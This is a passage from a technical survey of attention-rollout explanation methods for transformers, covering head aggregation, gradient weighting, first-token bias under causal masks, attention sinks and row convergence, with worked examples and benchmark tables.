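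If we rewire layer 2 so that its keep head reads entry 3 and its swap head reads entry 2, all content changes position exactly once, so every token ends at the other position. The four attention matrices stay the same, so any rule that uses only attention matrices gives the same result for both networks, however it combines the heads.

### When two heads connect

Elhage and colleagues describe what happens when one head moves content that an earlier head has already moved. They call the combination a virtual attention head. It has its own attention pattern and its own matrix for what it reads and writes:

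$$A^{h_2\circ h_1} = A^{h_2}A^{h_1}, \qquad W_{OV}^{h_2\circ h_1} = W_{OV}^{h_2}\,W_{OV}^{h_1}$$

Rollout multiplies the attention patterns but leaves out the product of the two heads' $W_{OV}$ matrices, where $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$. If the earlier head writes only in directions that the later head's value projection maps to zero, this product is zero and nothing passes through the pair. This is the case for KS and SK in the original example.

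In a trained model the product is rarely exactly zero, but it can be small. A head in ViT-base reads and writes at most 64 dimensions of a 768-dimensional vector. Elhage and colleagues give a typical range of a tenth to a hundredth of the vector's dimensions, which leaves heads plenty of room to avoid each other. They measure the overlap as

$$\frac{\lVert W_{OV}^{h_2}W_{OV}^{h_1}\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{OV}^{h_2}\rVert_F\,\lVert W_{OV}^{h_1}\rVert_F}$$

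where the subscript F means the square root of the sum of the squared entries. They then subtract the value that random matrices of the same shape would give.

They applied this to a small language model with two layers of attention and no feed-forward networks. A software bug affected the original chart of the results, and the corrected chart shows more connections between heads. In a separate experiment that did not depend on the chart, they saved the model's attention patterns and reran the model several times with those patterns fixed. The first run left out all head outputs, the second included only what the heads compute from the original token vectors, and each later run added one more step. The difference in prediction error between successive runs measures how much the longer routes contribute.

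Virtual heads had only a small effect in this model. Rollout with α = 1/2 would give them a quarter of the total weight, as it does in any two-layer model. Elhage and colleagues suspect that virtual heads matter more in larger models, partly because there are so many of them. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 144 heads and 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers. We can't tell from their experiment how many of these pairs matter in an image classifier.

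Heads also interact in ways that no product of attention patterns describes. The same language model contains induction heads, which search the text for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. They rely on a first-layer head that records the previous token at each position. An induction head uses this record in its keys to determine where to attend, and need not pass it on as content. Rollout would still trace part of the output to the token before the copied one, because it treats every attention weight as a transfer of content.

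### Heads that write little or cancel out

Averaging also ignores how much each head adds to a token's representation. Suppose that in one of 12 heads, CLS gives 0.9 of its attention to one patch, while the other 11 heads spread their attention evenly over 197 tokens and add almost nothing. The patch supplies about 90% of what the layer adds to CLS, but its averaged attention weight is only 0.08.

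The opposite error occurs when heads cancel each other out. If two heads each give a patch a weight of 0.6, but one subtracts the vector that the other adds, the patch contributes nothing, yet its average weight is still 0.6. The norm-based matrices from the BERT studies handle both cases within a layer because they sum the heads' vectors before measuring the length of the total, but they don't show which later heads use the result.

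### Minimum, maximum and separate heads

Several methods keep the attention weights and change only how they combine them across heads. *There is More to Attention* (2025) lists the minimum and maximum over heads as common alternatives to the mean. The minimum keeps only as much weight as every head gives a connection. The maximum keeps a connection if a single head weights it strongly, even if that head adds nothing to the layer's output.

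Taking the minimum or maximum over heads also changes the balance between attention and the residual connection. As with PnPXAI's default settings, attention gets a share of s/(1 + s), where s is the sum of a row's combined weights. For the minimum, s is at most 1, so the share is at most one half. For the maximum, s lies between 1 and the number of heads, so the share can be as high as 12/13 in ViT-base, which has 12 heads. The minimum may look better than the mean simply because it lowers an attention share that was too high, if image models resemble BERT in this respect.

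In the two-token network, the minimum over heads is zero everywhere, so only the identity is left. This happens to be right for the original wiring but is completely wrong for the other. The maximum gives token 2 a share of 0.44 in output 1, which for the original wiring is slightly worse than the mean's 0.375.

*There is More to Attention* instead aggregates each head's attention over the layers separately. In each head's map, it keeps only values that stand out from the mean, using a threshold based on the map's standard deviation, and then combines the filtered maps. It does this because heads with flat attention maps would dilute the strong signals of others in an average. However, head 3 in one layer has no built-in link to head 3 in the next. Renumbering the heads of a single layer, together with their weights, would not change anything the model computes, but it would change the map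 produced by a method that joins heads by number.

*Decomposed Attention Fusion in MLLMs for Training-Free Video Reasoning Segmentation* (2025) still averages the heads, but weights each one. In a language model that also processes video, it takes the largest attention value on any visual token in each row of a head's matrix, then averages these values over the rows to get the head's weight. This reduces the influence of heads that barely attend to the video, but not of a head that attends strongly to one visual token and adds nothing to the layer's output.

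### Weighting heads by their effect on a class

To find out what a head's attention does to the prediction, one needs information from the rest of the network. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, get it from gradients. They argue that a simple average distorts the maps because heads differ in importance, and replace it with

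$$\bar A = \frac{1}{H}\sum_h \big(\nabla A^h \odot A^h\big)^+, \qquad \nabla A^h = \frac{\partial y_t}{\partial A^h}$$

Here $y_t$ is the model's score for class t. The gradient measures how much that score would rise if an attention weight rose slightly. The method multiplies each weight by its gradient, sets negative results to zero (the superscript +) and averages over the heads. The end-to-end matrix starts as the identity, and each layer from the first to the last updates it:

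$$R \leftarrow R + \bar A R$$

This is the same as left-multiplying R by $I + \bar A$, so the method is still a rollout, but with different layer matrices.

The chain rule shows why the gradient helps. Leaving normalisation aside again, the gradient for the weight that position i gives to position j is

$$\frac{\partial y_t}{\partial A^h_{ij}} = g_i \cdot \big(W_O^h W_V^h x_j\big)$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of the class score with respect to position i's vector after the attention step. If the head writes almost nothing, the right-hand factor is small. If it writes in a direction that no later component uses, the dot product is zero. If what it writes lowers the class score, the dot product is negative and the method drops it.

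The formula also makes the map depend on the class, because the gradients start from $y_t$ and choosing another class changes every $g_i$. Rollout uses no gradients, so its map is the same for every class. In 2020, Chefer and colleagues gave examples from an earlier version of their method, which produced a different map for each object in pictures with two objects. Most of the other methods they tried, including rollout, highlighted nearly the same areas for both objects.

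In the two-token network, let the class score be entry 4 at position 1 and let both tokens have a content of 1. For the original wiring, the rule gives

$$\bar A^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \bar A^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first row of R is then (2.5, 0.5), so token 2's share is 0.17. The same calculation for the rewired network gives 0.50.

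| Token 2's share of output 1 | Original wiring | Rewired |
|---|---|---|
| Correct value | 0 | 1 |
| Mean over heads, α = 1/2 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Minimum over heads | 0 | 0 |
| Maximum over heads | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Gradient-weighted | 0.17 | 0.50 |

Gradient weighting is the only method in the table that distinguishes the two networks, though it gets neither quite right. The error comes from the identity matrix. In the original wiring, the layer 2 swap head takes token 1's content from entry 3 of position 2. The product also counts token 2 as a source for that head, because the residual connection keeps token 2's content in entry 1 of position 2, which the head doesn't read. The routes that use attention in both layers have a product of (0.5, 0), which correctly traces them entirely to token 1.

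Dropping negative values before averaging also hides cancellation between heads. If one head raises the class score through a patch by 0.3 and another lowers it by the same amount, the two effects cancel in the model. The method averages 0.3 and 0, so it gives the patch a score of 0.15. Chefer and colleagues criticised rollout for adding up contributions that should cancel, but their own rule only partly solves this problem.

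The method has no fixed attention share either, because the size of $\bar A$ depends on the size of the gradients. Chefer and colleagues note that gradient weighting usually makes the values of $\bar A$ small. The product is then close to the identity plus the sum of the $\bar A$ matrices, so routes with a single attention step dominate. In a 12-layer model, standard rollout gives those routes only 0.3% of the weight.

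The 2020 method multiplies the gradients by relevance scores rather than by attention weights. It gets these scores from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which assigns a score of 1 to the chosen class and works backwards, dividing each unit's score among its inputs according to their contributions. Residual connections make this unstable. If the two branches contribute 1,000 and −999 to a sum of 1, their relevance scores are also 1,000 and −999. Chefer and colleagues rescale the two branches at every addition to keep the scores bounded. The 2021 version doesn't need LRP and is easier to implement.

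### Masking and segmentation on ImageNet

Chefer and colleagues tested the 2020 method on ViT-base with the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They masked between 10% and 90% of each image's pixels, recorded how often the model's top answer was still correct, and measured the area under this accuracy curve. With a faithful map, accuracy should fall quickly when the highest-scoring pixels are masked first, so a smaller area is better, and hold up when the lowest-scoring pixels are masked first, so a larger area is better.

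They also compared the maps with hand-drawn outlines of the objects in 4,276 images. Pixel accuracy is the percentage of pixels a map correctly assigns to object or background. Overlap is the area the map and the outline share, divided by the area they cover together, averaged over object and background.

| Percent | Highest first (lower is better) | Lowest first (higher is better) | Pixel accuracy | Overlap |
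|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 34.06 | 41.52 | 64.44 | 40.82 |
| Last-layer attention | 23.99 | 45.55 | 67.84 | 46.37 |
| Rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 | 73.54 | 55.42 |
| Last-layer attention, heads weighted by LRP | 19.64 | 50.49 | 76.31 | 57.94 |
| Gradients and LRP, last layer | 18.01 | 52.43 | 78.32 | 59.93 |
| Gradients and LRP, all layers | 17.03 | 54.16 | 79.70 | 61.95 |

Grad-CAM, in the first row, is a popular method for convolutional networks (image models that slide small filters over the picture). It weights each feature in a late layer by the average gradient of the chosen class's score with respect to that feature.

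The full method did best on every measure, but its lead over rollout in the masking tests was moderate. It led by 3.0 points when masking started with the highest-scored pixels and by 1.1 points when it started with the lowest. Its lead on overlap was larger, at 6.5 points.

Weighting the heads made more difference than multiplying the layers. Compared with raw last-layer attention, weighting the heads by gradients and LRP in that layer alone lowered the highest-first score by 6.0 points, and extending the method to all layers by multiplication lowered it by only 1.0 more. Rollout, which multiplies averaged heads, lowered it by 3.9 points. Weighting the heads by LRP in one layer did slightly better on that test than rollout through all 12, but rollout did better when the lowest-scored pixels came first.

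The gradients accounted for only part of the gain. When Chefer and colleagues replaced them with attention weights but kept the relevance scores, the highest-first score was 18.23, still better than rollout's 20.05. The lowest-first score fell to 52.88, slightly below rollout's. These tests used the class the model predicted. Switching to the true class improved the full method's scores to 16.04 (highest-first) and 55.04 (lowest-first).

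### An audit that defends rollout

Five years later, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) reached a more favourable view of rollout in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*. They trained four networks on 64-by-64-pixel maps of silicon wafers, which show whether each chip passed or failed a test. The networks had to classify each map as one of nine patterns, such as a ring of failed chips or a scratch. One of the networks was ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer with 12 layers, three heads per layer and patches of 4 by 4 pixels.

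Their main test sets pixels to zero in order of importance and averages the predicted class's probability from no pixels removed to all pixels removed. As in the highest-first test, lower is better. They paired rollout with ViT-Tiny and Grad-CAM with the other networks, and measured each pair on 594 samples from three training runs. Rollout scored 0.211. Grad-CAM scored 0.432 on Swin-Tiny, a transformer that processes images in stages like a convolutional network, and 0.495 and 0.525 on two convolutional networks.

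These pairs differ in both model and method, so comparisons on ViT-Tiny alone are more informative:

| Order of pixel removal on ViT-Tiny | Score |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.480 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.492 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.367 |
| Rollout | 0.211 |
| RISE | 0.093 |

The figures for last-layer attention and rollout are averages over three training runs. The others come from a single run, in which rollout scored 0.221. Rollout beat last-layer attention in every run, with scores of 0.19 to 0.22 against 0.34 to 0.40. RISE, a black-box method, runs the model on 4,000 randomly masked copies of an image and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that leave the class probability high. RISE closely resembles the test, since both set pixels to zero, and this probably helps its score.

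Jia and colleagues explain rollout's result with the native-readout hypothesis, which holds that an explanation is more faithful the closer it stays to the operations that produce the model's decision. They describe rollout as the "minimal-distance readout of the Transformer's routing matrices" because it takes the attention weights directly from the forward pass. They acknowledge that the model never averages its heads or multiplies the averages across layers, and that the hypothesis doesn't imply that such methods are the best available.

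### Where the two studies conflict

In both studies, rollout ranks above last-layer attention, which ranks above Grad-CAM. The two groups disagree about gradients. Chefer and colleagues think attention weights are only a small part of what a head computes, and that gradients supply some of the rest. Jia and colleagues see a gradient method as reconstructing importance from outside, further from the decision. They left out Chefer and colleagues' method because they wanted the most direct reading of attention for their test, and list its absence as a limitation.

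Jia and colleagues' evidence against gradients on ViT-Tiny is that Grad-CAM scored no better than random. The score is probably due to where they applied Grad-CAM, which was the last encoder layer. The classifier reads only CLS, so changing a patch's vector after that layer has no effect on the class score, and the patch's gradient is zero. Chefer and colleagues had pointed this out in 2020, and applied Grad-CAM to the last layer's CLS attention instead. One of Jia and colleagues' Grad-CAM maps for ViT-Tiny is blank, as expected with zero gradients. Grad-CAM's score is therefore weak evidence against gradients taken at the attention weights of every layer.

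The two-token network is also evidence against calling rollout a direct reading of the model's routing, because the attention matrices don't determine which heads connect. When both methods explain the same ViT-base on ImageNet, the version with gradients and relevance performs better.

That comparison may not apply to wafer maps. In their masking tests, Chefer and colleagues recorded whether the top answer was correct, while Jia and colleagues recorded a probability, which can fall a long way before the answer changes. A photograph can also contain objects from several classes, so a map that ignores the class may highlight the wrong one. A wafer map has one label and a plain background, so rollout is less likely to make this mistake. ViT-Tiny also has only three heads per layer, so averaging merges fewer of them, and there are about 531,000 full sequences of heads instead of 9 trillion.

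The choice of replacement for the removed pixels matters even more. On a wafer map, zero is the value of the empty background, so setting pixels to zero removes the chips. When Jia and colleagues blurred the pixels instead, rollout's score worsened from 0.221 to 0.693, and Grad-CAM on one of the convolutional networks had the best score, 0.559. They suggest that blurring a small cluster of failed chips leaves enough of it visible for the classifier. Scores under blurring therefore depend partly on how much of a defect remains visible. Jia and colleagues conclude that a faithfulness score applies to a particular combination of model, explanation method and replacement.

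Results on a second dataset cast doubt on using object outlines to judge faithfulness. Jia and colleagues fine-tuned pre-trained models to tell good products from defective ones in photographs of 15 kinds of objects and materials, and tested the maps on 200 defective examples. With a pre-trained ViT-Tiny, rollout scored 0.770 in the removal test, where lower is better, compared with 0.857 for last-layer attention and 0.656 for RISE. But rollout's overlap with the hand-marked defects was 0.244, about twice RISE's 0.116, so it showed where the defect was better than RISE did, even though it was worse at finding the pixels that affected the model's answer. The overlap scores on ImageNet, where Chefer and colleagues' method had its largest lead over rollout, may likewise measure how well a map outlines an object rather than how much the model relies on those pixels.

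## Decoder language models: the causal mask and attention sinks

A decoder's causal mask, which hides later positions, makes rollout attribute more of every output to the first token as the number of layers grows. This happens regardless of how the heads are combined, even if every position spreads its attention evenly. Attention sinks, which are tokens that draw a lot of attention but carry little content, make the problem worse in trained decoders.

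### Why the first token absorbs the flow

The first position can attend only to itself, so the first row of every attention matrix is a 1 followed by zeros. The same is true of every layer matrix, whatever the attention share α. As rollout traces an output back through the layers, the causal mask allows weight only to stay at the same position or move to an earlier one, so weight that reaches position 1 can't leave.

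Two tokens are enough to show how fast this happens. Suppose the second position divides its attention equally between the two tokens in every layer, and α = 1/2. Then

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.25 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R = M^L = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1-0.75^L & 0.75^L \end{pmatrix}$$

The second token keeps three quarters of its own flow at each layer, which leaves 3% after 12 layers and 0.01% after 32. A smaller attention share slows the loss. At α = 0.2, roughly the value for BERT-base, the second token keeps 28% after 12 layers and 3% after 32.

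Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derived an exact formula for uniform causal attention with any number of tokens. For the last of n outputs, it simplifies to

$$R_{nj} = \binom{n-1}{j-1}\sum_{m=j}^{n}(-1)^{m-j}\binom{n-j}{m-j}\Big(1-\alpha+\frac{\alpha}{m}\Big)^{L}$$

With ten tokens, 12 layers and α = 1/2, this calculation traces 85% of the output at token 10 to token 1, 9% to token 2 and 0.08% to token 10 itself. The calculation doesn't use the tokens' content, so the pattern comes entirely from the mask.

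Rollout can also trace nearly the whole output to a vector that holds no information about what the user wrote. Position 1 can attend only to itself, so its vector depends only on token 1 at every layer. Many models put the same beginning-of-text marker in front of every input, so the vectors at that position are identical for all texts.

### What happens to the metrics

The two-token network gives these values at α = 1/2:

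| | 1 layer | 2 layers | 12 layers | 32 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output 2's share from its own token | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.0001 |
| Input diversity of output 2 | 1.75 | 1.98 | 1.15 | 1.00 |
| Flow entropy | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| Output concentration | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Input diversity and flow entropy rise at first because output 2 starts with most of its weight on its own token and then passes through a nearly even split. They then fall towards their minimum, while output concentration rises towards 1. Any difference in flow entropy between a 12-layer decoder and a 32-layer decoder would therefore mostly reflect their different depths.

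The first position also looks like a bottleneck at almost every layer. In the 12-layer version of the network, its pass-through mass is 0.98 after layer 1 and 0.91 after layer 6, compared with an even share of 0.5. A search for bottleneck tokens in a decoder will find the first token regardless of the text.

### Corrections for the mask

Abnar and Zuidema recognised this bias and suggested normalising by the receptive field of attention, which is the number of visible positions. None of the simple ways to do this works well.

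Dividing each row of R by the number of positions its token can attend to leaves the shares within the row unchanged. Dividing the attention rows in every layer by the same counts makes the bias worse, because position 1 keeps its full weight while later positions lose some. In the two-token network, this lowers the second token's share of output 2 after 12 layers from 3.2% to 1.1%.

Another option is to divide column j by n − j + 1, the number of positions that can attend to token j. In the ten-token example, this reduces the first token's share of the last output only from 85% to 80%. The divisors differ by at most a factor of ten regardless of depth, while the absorption grows with each layer.

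Some users delete the first token and rescale the rest. In the ten-token example, token 2 then gets 60% of the remaining weight, even though attention was uniform throughout.

Comparing R with the matrix that uniform attention would give for the same mask, depth and α makes more sense. A token whose share is well above this baseline receives more than the mask alone would produce. The comparison is unstable for late tokens, whose baseline can be close to zero, as with the 0.08% above. Chowdhury describes a related correction by Hsieh and colleagues (2024), who subtracted the purely positional part of a model's attention at inference time and improved the model's use of information in the middle of long inputs.

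For the maximum-flow method, Metzger and colleagues proposed a condition they call positional independence, which requires every token's corrected score to be c if every connection in the decoder has the same capacity c. With two or more layers, the uncorrected maximum flow from token m to output i is c(i − m + 1), because flow can pass through any of the i − m + 1 positions from m to i, inclusive. Dividing by i − m + 1 meets the condition.

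Their paper instead gives the divisor as 1 + (O − (n − m)) − m for input position m and predicted position n, where O is the number of output tokens. This simplifies to 1 + O − n, which doesn't depend on m, so it can't change the ranking of input tokens and doesn't satisfy the condition. The printed formula may be a misprint.

Dividing by i − m + 1 also corrects the maximum flow for uniform causal attention without residual connections. The uncorrected flow is then (i − m + 1)/i for any depth of two layers or more, so for the last of ten outputs it ranges from 0.1 for the last input token to 1 for the first. Maximum flow therefore favours early tokens too, but here its bias doesn't grow with depth as rollout's does.

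### Theorems about collapse onto the first token

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that the drift also occurs when attention is not uniform. They studied decoders with one head per layer and no residual connections, so the end-to-end matrix is the product of the attention matrices. They assumed that the query and key matrices, and the products of the value matrices, are bounded in size. The attention scores then stay within a fixed range, so softmax gives every visible position a weight of at least some ε > 0.

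Under these assumptions, the first token's share of every output approaches 1 as the number of layers grows. For any later token j, the share is at most

$$P_{ij} \le C\,\big(1-(j-1)\varepsilon\big)^{t}$$

where t counts the layers from zero and C is a constant below 1. The proof follows the weight on positions j and later. At every layer, each of these positions gives at least ε to each of the j − 1 positions before j, and the mask prevents any of that weight from coming back.

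The theorem gives the direction of the drift but only a loose bound on its speed in a real model. If the scores in a row span a range of 10 and the text has 1,000 tokens, the guaranteed ε is about 1 in 22 million, so the bound for the second token takes about 22 million layers to shrink by a factor of e. Actual attention usually moves weight much faster than this worst case.

Wu and colleagues extended the result to two other masks. With a sliding window, each position attends to only a fixed number of recent positions, but the weight still ends up on the first token of the whole text. This takes more layers because the weight can move back only one window per layer. For 1,001 tokens and a window of 101, the last position needs ten layers before any of its weight can reach the first token. With a prefix mask, the first K tokens can all attend to one another, and the weight collects on those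 K tokens, with each keeping a positive share.

Their results for positional encodings describe a competition between distance and depth. ALiBi, one such encoding, subtracts a penalty of m from an attention score for every position of distance. A single layer then favours recent tokens. Over several layers, the share of a token x positions back is proportional, up to constant factors, to

$$\binom{t+x}{x}\,e^{-mx}$$

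The first factor counts the paths and grows with distance, while the second is the penalty. With 12 layers (t = 11) and m = 0.8, the value in Wu and colleagues' experiments, a token nine positions back has 167,960 paths. Each path has a weight of about 0.0007, so their total weight is about 125, compared with 1 for the position's own token. The total weight peaks at a distance of about t/(eᵐ − 1), so each added layer here moves the peak about 0.8 positions further back.

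RoPE, the position encoding in many current models, rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. Wu and colleagues find the same competition with RoPE, but a weaker preference for recent tokens.

### How the residual connection changes the prediction

Real decoders don't show a complete collapse. Herasimchyk and colleagues measured how strongly each position affects the next-token prediction and found that influence was often highest at the beginning and end of the text. They therefore added the residual connection to the theory, with an attention share α that can vary by layer.

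In their main theorem, the result depends on whether the sum of the attention shares over all layers stays finite as the network gets deeper. If it does, every token keeps a positive share of its own output. Otherwise, the first token's share still approaches 1. This happens in standard rollout, which adds 1/2 to the sum at every layer. When α is fixed, the residual connection only delays the collapse, as the factor of 0.75 did in the two-token network.

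The same network can produce either outcome, depending on how quickly the attention share falls with depth. If layer ℓ has an attention share of 1/ℓ², the shares add up to about 1.64, and the second token keeps at least 36% of its own flow however many layers follow. If the share is 1/ℓ, the sum grows without limit. The second token then keeps 16% of its own flow after 12 layers and 10% after 32, and the amount approaches zero as more layers are added.

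No finite model belongs to either case, so the two cases can't be used to determine whether a given decoder "collapses". Herasimchyk and colleagues also say they have not shown that the measured shares have a finite sum. In practice, the useful quantity is the sum of the shares over the model's actual layers, which is 16 for a 32-layer decoder at α = 1/2 and 6.4 at α = 0.2.

For a finite number of layers, they prove that adding layers moves the weight towards the start of the text, while a stronger residual connection or a positional encoding that favours recent tokens moves it towards the end. The proofs assume that later positions attend, on the whole, to later tokens, which was almost exactly true of the averaged matrices they used.

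These shifts often produce a profile that is high at both ends and low in the middle, but they don't guarantee it. Herasimchyk and colleagues construct a three-token example that meets their assumption but gives the middle token 84% of the last output's weight, the first token 2%, and the last token 14%.

Their predictions agree well with measured influence, but this doesn't show that measured values of α are enough to repair rollout in a decoder, because the predictions don't use the head averages that standard rollout multiplies. They use position-only weights for the ALiBi models and scores similar to ALTI's for the RoPE models.

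### The same bias before training

Chowdhury objects that measuring attention shares in trained models can't separate the effect of the architecture from that of training. In an untrained decoder, queries and keys are random, so attention is close to uniform and the exact formula should apply. Chowdhury tested this on a 24-layer Qwen2 model with random weights and 2,048 tokens, measuring how strongly the final vector responds to each input position. The rank correlation between these measurements and the formula was 0.99, and removing RoPE made almost no difference.

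The measured profile was high at both ends, and Chowdhury attributes the peak at the last token to the residual connection. That explanation requires a small attention share α. With 24 layers and α = 1/2, the standard value in rollout, the last token would keep only 0.5²⁴ of its own flow, or about 6 in 100 million. This is far below an even share of 1 in 2,048, so standard rollout would not show the peak. The last token reaches the even share only if α is below about 0.27.

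Language models also tend to retrieve facts less accurately from the middle of a long text than from either end, a problem known as "lost in the middle". Chowdhury's result suggests that the architecture predisposes models to this problem. But when Wu and colleagues trained small networks, retrieval was best at both ends only if the training data put the relevant item at the beginning or the end. With unbiased training data, the networks favoured early positions, especially when they had more layers.

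Wu and colleagues measured retrieval accuracy in networks without the residual connections that Chowdhury credits for the peak at the end. Chowdhury measured sensitivity instead, and explicitly doesn't claim that it predicts retrieval accuracy. The case for an architectural bias in influence is strong, but it is still unclear how much of the retrieval problem this bias explains.

### When different texts give the same map

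In trained decoders, attention sinks speed up the absorption. If every later position gives a share s of its attention to the first token, the weight that has not yet reached that token is multiplied by 1 − αs at each layer, regardless of text length. With s = 0.7 and α = 1/2, all other tokens together account for only 0.6% of an output's rollout weight after 12 layers. Lowering α to 0.2, which raises the residual share to 0.8, increases this to 16% after 12 layers, but it falls to 0.8% after 32. Correcting the residual share alone therefore doesn't stop rollout from assigning almost all the weight to the first token in a deep decoder with strong sinks.

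In 2025, Liang and colleagues compared rollout maps across language models, including six decoders from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. They plotted the maps of two different texts for Qwen2-1.5B and Llama-3.2-3B. The maps of the two texts looked much the same because nearly all the weight fell on a few unimportant tokens, such as Llama's beginning-of-text marker. They report the same pattern in other models. They had to set the largest values to zero to make any other structure visible.

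Liang and colleagues made separate maps for routes of different lengths and found that sinks were weakest for routes with one attention step and stronger for those with two. They take this as a sign that a model needs fewer rounds of mixing than it has layers.

The causal mask could produce much of this pattern without sinks. For long texts with uniform attention, by Chowdhury's formula, the first tenth of the text gets 10% of the last output's weight after one attention step, 33% after two, 60% after three and 97% after six. Six is the average number of steps in a 12-layer model at α = 1/2. An increase in the first token's share from one-step to two-step maps is therefore not evidence that the second step was useless to the model. Comparing the maps with those of uniform attention would show how much the sinks add.

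### What attention sinks do

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies of sinks. It defines a sink as a token that both receives far more attention than other tokens and carries little information relevant to the task. It reports that in Llama and other widely used models, the first token often receives the largest weight in 98% of the heads. Punctuation and words with little meaning can also become sinks.

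Under one common test, a token is a sink if its column sum in the attention matrix is more than a chosen multiple of the average, such as 1,000 times. Each row sums to 1, so the average column sum is 1 and no column sum can exceed the number of tokens. With a threshold of 1,000, the test therefore can't detect a sink in a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer, however much attention the first token gets.

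A widely discussed explanation of attention sinks is that they let a head contribute almost nothing when it has nothing relevant to attend to. Softmax makes the weights in every row sum to 1, so if a head responds to a particular kind of word and the text contains no such word, its attention must still go somewhere. If most of it goes to a token whose projected vector is short, the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Su and colleagues discuss this under the name no-op theory, after the computer instruction that does nothing.

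Wu and colleagues offer another explanation, based on the mask. They argue that the first token is a natural sink because it can reach every other position, directly or through intermediate ones. Chowdhury goes further and calls the mask the true origin of sinks. Wu and colleagues cite experiments by Gu and colleagues in which a sliding window left the sink on the first token of the whole text instead of creating one at the start of each window. With a prefix mask, all the prefix tokens became sinks.

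But the theorems concern the product of many attention matrices, whereas a sink is a large weight in a single matrix. Under uniform attention, position 1,000 gives the first token only 0.1% of its attention in each layer, yet the product still drifts towards that token. This drift therefore doesn't explain why a trained head gives the first token most of its weight. BERT also has sinks, on its CLS and SEP tokens, although it has no causal mask.

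Wu and colleagues also cite a finding that sinks became weaker when softmax was replaced with a function that allows weights of exactly zero, which fits the softmax explanation. Both explanations may be partly right. Softmax may create the need for a sink, and the mask may make the first token a convenient place for it.

### Reducing attention to chosen tokens

A more direct way to test whether a high-flow token matters is to reduce the attention to it and measure how the prediction changes. *ATMAN* (Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea to explain the outputs of generative models. It multiplies one token's attention scores at a time by 0.1 before softmax, in every head and layer. The token's importance is the resulting increase in the model's loss on a chosen continuation. This takes one run per token but no gradients. It also leaves the token's own vector in place, so the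 input stays closer to the model's training data than it does with blank-out.

In one example, the prompt is "Ben likes to eat burgers and" and the continuation is "fries". The model's initial loss on "fries" was 1.72, and "burgers" was the most important token, with a score of 14.2. Rollout would probably have ranked another word highest. If each word is one token, uniform attention over 24 layers at α = 1/2 traces 99.5% of the last position's output to "Ben".

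Deiseroth and colleagues wrote that rollout is efficient but often emphasises irrelevant tokens, mainly because it ignores which answer is being explained. However, the causal mask alone would make rollout give the first token more weight, even if the model had only one possible answer.

The method of Deiseroth and colleagues also has faults. Attention scores can be negative, and multiplying a score of −4 by 0.1 raises it to −0.4, which gives the token more attention instead of less. Suppressing a single token can miss information that several tokens share. In images, many patches show the same object, so the method suppresses all patches with similar vectors together.

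Sinks also complicate tests that block attention. Suppose a head gives 0.7 of its attention to a sink with a projected vector of zero, and 0.3 to a word with a projected vector of length 10. The head writes a vector of length 3. If an experimenter blocks all attention to the sink, softmax gives the word all the weight, and the length rises to 10. The prediction may change a great deal even though the sink contributed nothing to the head's original output. The test correctly shows that the model depends on the sink, but it would still be wrong to attribute 70% of the head's content to the sink, as rollout does.

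To tell these cases apart, one can set the sink's value vector to zero and leave the attention weights unchanged. If the prediction stays the same, the token mattered only as a place to put attention. According to Su and colleagues, techniques that save memory by discarding parts of a long text are often designed to keep the sink tokens, which suggests that models rely on having such a place.

Herasimchyk and colleagues' blank-out tests put an upper limit on the first token's average influence. Without residual connections, rollout puts almost all its weight at the start of the text, and the average distance between this prediction and the measured profile was 0.64 of the text's length. The average position of the measured influence was therefore about 64% of the way through the text. Even if all the remaining influence came from the last token, the first token could have at most about 36%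 of the total.

By contrast, early positions did matter more in Wu and colleagues' small networks. They gave each network eight labeled items followed by a new item, and the network had to output the label of the item that matched it. To test for bias, they put the same two items in the first and middle positions and changed only which one was correct. The networks did better when the correct item came first, and the advantage grew with depth. These networks had no residual connections, so information could reach the output only through repeated attention, as rollout without the residual term assumes.

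Pre-trained models are also sensitive to particular places in a text, which a general drift towards the start can't predict. Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents without separators and compared a pre-trained Qwen2 model with an untrained one. The pre-trained model's sensitivity rose sharply wherever a new document began, while the untrained model's changed smoothly across the borders.

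## A tabular age predictor: why deep products make all rows alike

In a decoder, the causal mask determines where rollout's weight ends up. Deep products also make the rows of R alike in models without a mask, but there the attention patterns determine which inputs get the weight. Biccari and colleagues studied this with a transformer that predicts a person's age from a table of blood and clinical measurements. Each token stands for one variable, such as albumin or glucose, and can attend to every other token.

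### How multiplication pulls rows together

Every row of a layer matrix holds shares that sum to 1, so multiplying by the matrix replaces numbers with weighted averages of those numbers. If the tokens in the earlier three-token example at α = 1/2 have the values 0, 10 and 0, the positions have the values 3, 9 and 3 after layer 1, and 3.6, 7.8 and 3.6 after layer 2. The gap between the largest and smallest values shrinks from 10 to 6 to 4.2. It can never grow, because an average always lies within the range of the numbers being averaged.

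Dividing the final values by 10 gives the second column of R. The entries within every other column also move closer together with each layer, so the rows become more alike.

The Dobrushin coefficient κ measures how different the rows still are:

$$\kappa(R) = \tfrac12 \max_{i,k} \sum_j |R_{ij} - R_{kj}|$$

This measure of how much the rows differ is the share of weight that must move to turn one row into the other, for the two rows that differ most. It is 0 if all rows are equal and 1 if two outputs have no input in common.

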